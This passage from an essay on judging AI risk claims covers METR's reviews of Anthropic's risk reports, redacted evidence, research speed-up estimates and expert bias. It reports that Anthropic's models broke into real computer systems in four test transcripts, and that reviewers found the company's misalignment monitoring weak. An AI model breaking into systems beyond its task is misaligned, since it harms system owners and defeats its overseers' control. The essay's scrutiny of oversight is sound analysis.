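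METR's reviews are better evidence of its independence than its social ties or funding. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) replied that the company's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, but the sample was small, the questions were crude, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone.

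In October METR reviewed a different claim, that Anthropic's models as of July posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what their developers intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave Anthropic's safeguards and training much less weight than Anthropic did. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Based on some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

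METR and Anthropic agree that the risk is low but give different reasons, and a reader who learned only of the agreement would miss something equally important. If the risk is low because Anthropic has trained its models well, it may stay low as the models improve, but if it is low because the models can't yet do much harm, that reassurance will no longer hold once they can.

The October review was still far from fully independent. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so any error in the company's figures could have affected their conclusions too. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, though it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. The reviewers were in roughly the same position as the tester in the earlier example who relies on company data, although people who look for flaws in an argument have some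 chance of finding mistakes that its authors missed.

By November METR had much greater access, but the public did not. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. This partly solves the problem of silence in Milgrom's model, because someone outside the company has seen what it withheld. Readers still have to trust METR, which admitted that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

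Companies may be able to avoid such scrutiny unnoticed. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-made summary of an earlier METR assessment, lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI as participants and says that companies could withdraw silently. If that is right, nobody can draw a conclusion from a company's absence, since it may have withdrawn after seeing the results or never taken part.

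Anthropic's public and private statements about one speed-up run against the usual assumption that companies exaggerate in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, the company was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which it judged more likely too high than too low, but it also said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

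Like Google DeepMind, Anthropic had reasons to play down a speed-up as well as to advertise it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Someone who assumed that AI companies always exaggerate their systems' abilities might have lowered an estimate that was already somewhat cautious.

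Outside scrutiny can also improve what a company knows about itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic found the fourth case itself, but it might have overlooked it had it not been preparing to share its records with an outside group.

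### Whether to discount everyone

The best argument for discounting everyone's claims is that the experts may share a bias. Few people understand the newest models, and nearly all of them work for an AI company, used to work for one, or need one's permission to do their research. They read the same results and go to the same conferences. If they share a bias, averaging their opinions won't remove it, and the people best placed to measure it will have it too. Many leading researchers of the 1960s shared the mistake of reading too much into toy problems. Mizrahi goes further in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, asking why anyone should assume that an expert's judgement is evidence at all.

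But a listener who ignores everybody keeps their earlier beliefs, which also came from some source. The 20% in the earlier example might come from a half-remembered headline or a friend's opinion. Someone who gave no weight to any informed speaker would be trusting less informed ones without admitting it. Reuters Institute (2026) uses the term "epistemic nihilism" for the view that no source of knowledge can be trusted.

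Suspecting everyone also doesn't help tell honest speakers from dishonest ones. In October, Dario Amodei answered a critic by listing things Anthropic had done to its own disadvantage, including supporting a California safety law, refusing to sell to companies based in China and delaying Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays Amodei's point that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each of them. Mowshowitz agrees that these acts were to Anthropic's disadvantage, though he thinks it had little choice in several cases for other reasons. Critics are right to look for such motives, but if they would have found one whatever Anthropic did, finding one is not evidence about its sincerity.

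Executives, rival academics, government testers and sceptical authors also want different things, so their biases don't all favour the same conclusion. If they all accept a result, probably no single interest explains their agreement. In the earlier example, if the company leader and the committed sceptic both said yes on the basis of separate evidence, belief would rise from 20% to about 54%, and nearly all of the increase would come from the sceptic's answer.

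The argument against discounting everyone is the better one for claims about existing systems, because testers with different interests can examine the same model. It is weaker for predictions of AGI, which nobody can test yet, because the forecasters who disagree about its date are mostly interpreting the same published trends. More forecasters on either side should therefore change a listener's mind very little.
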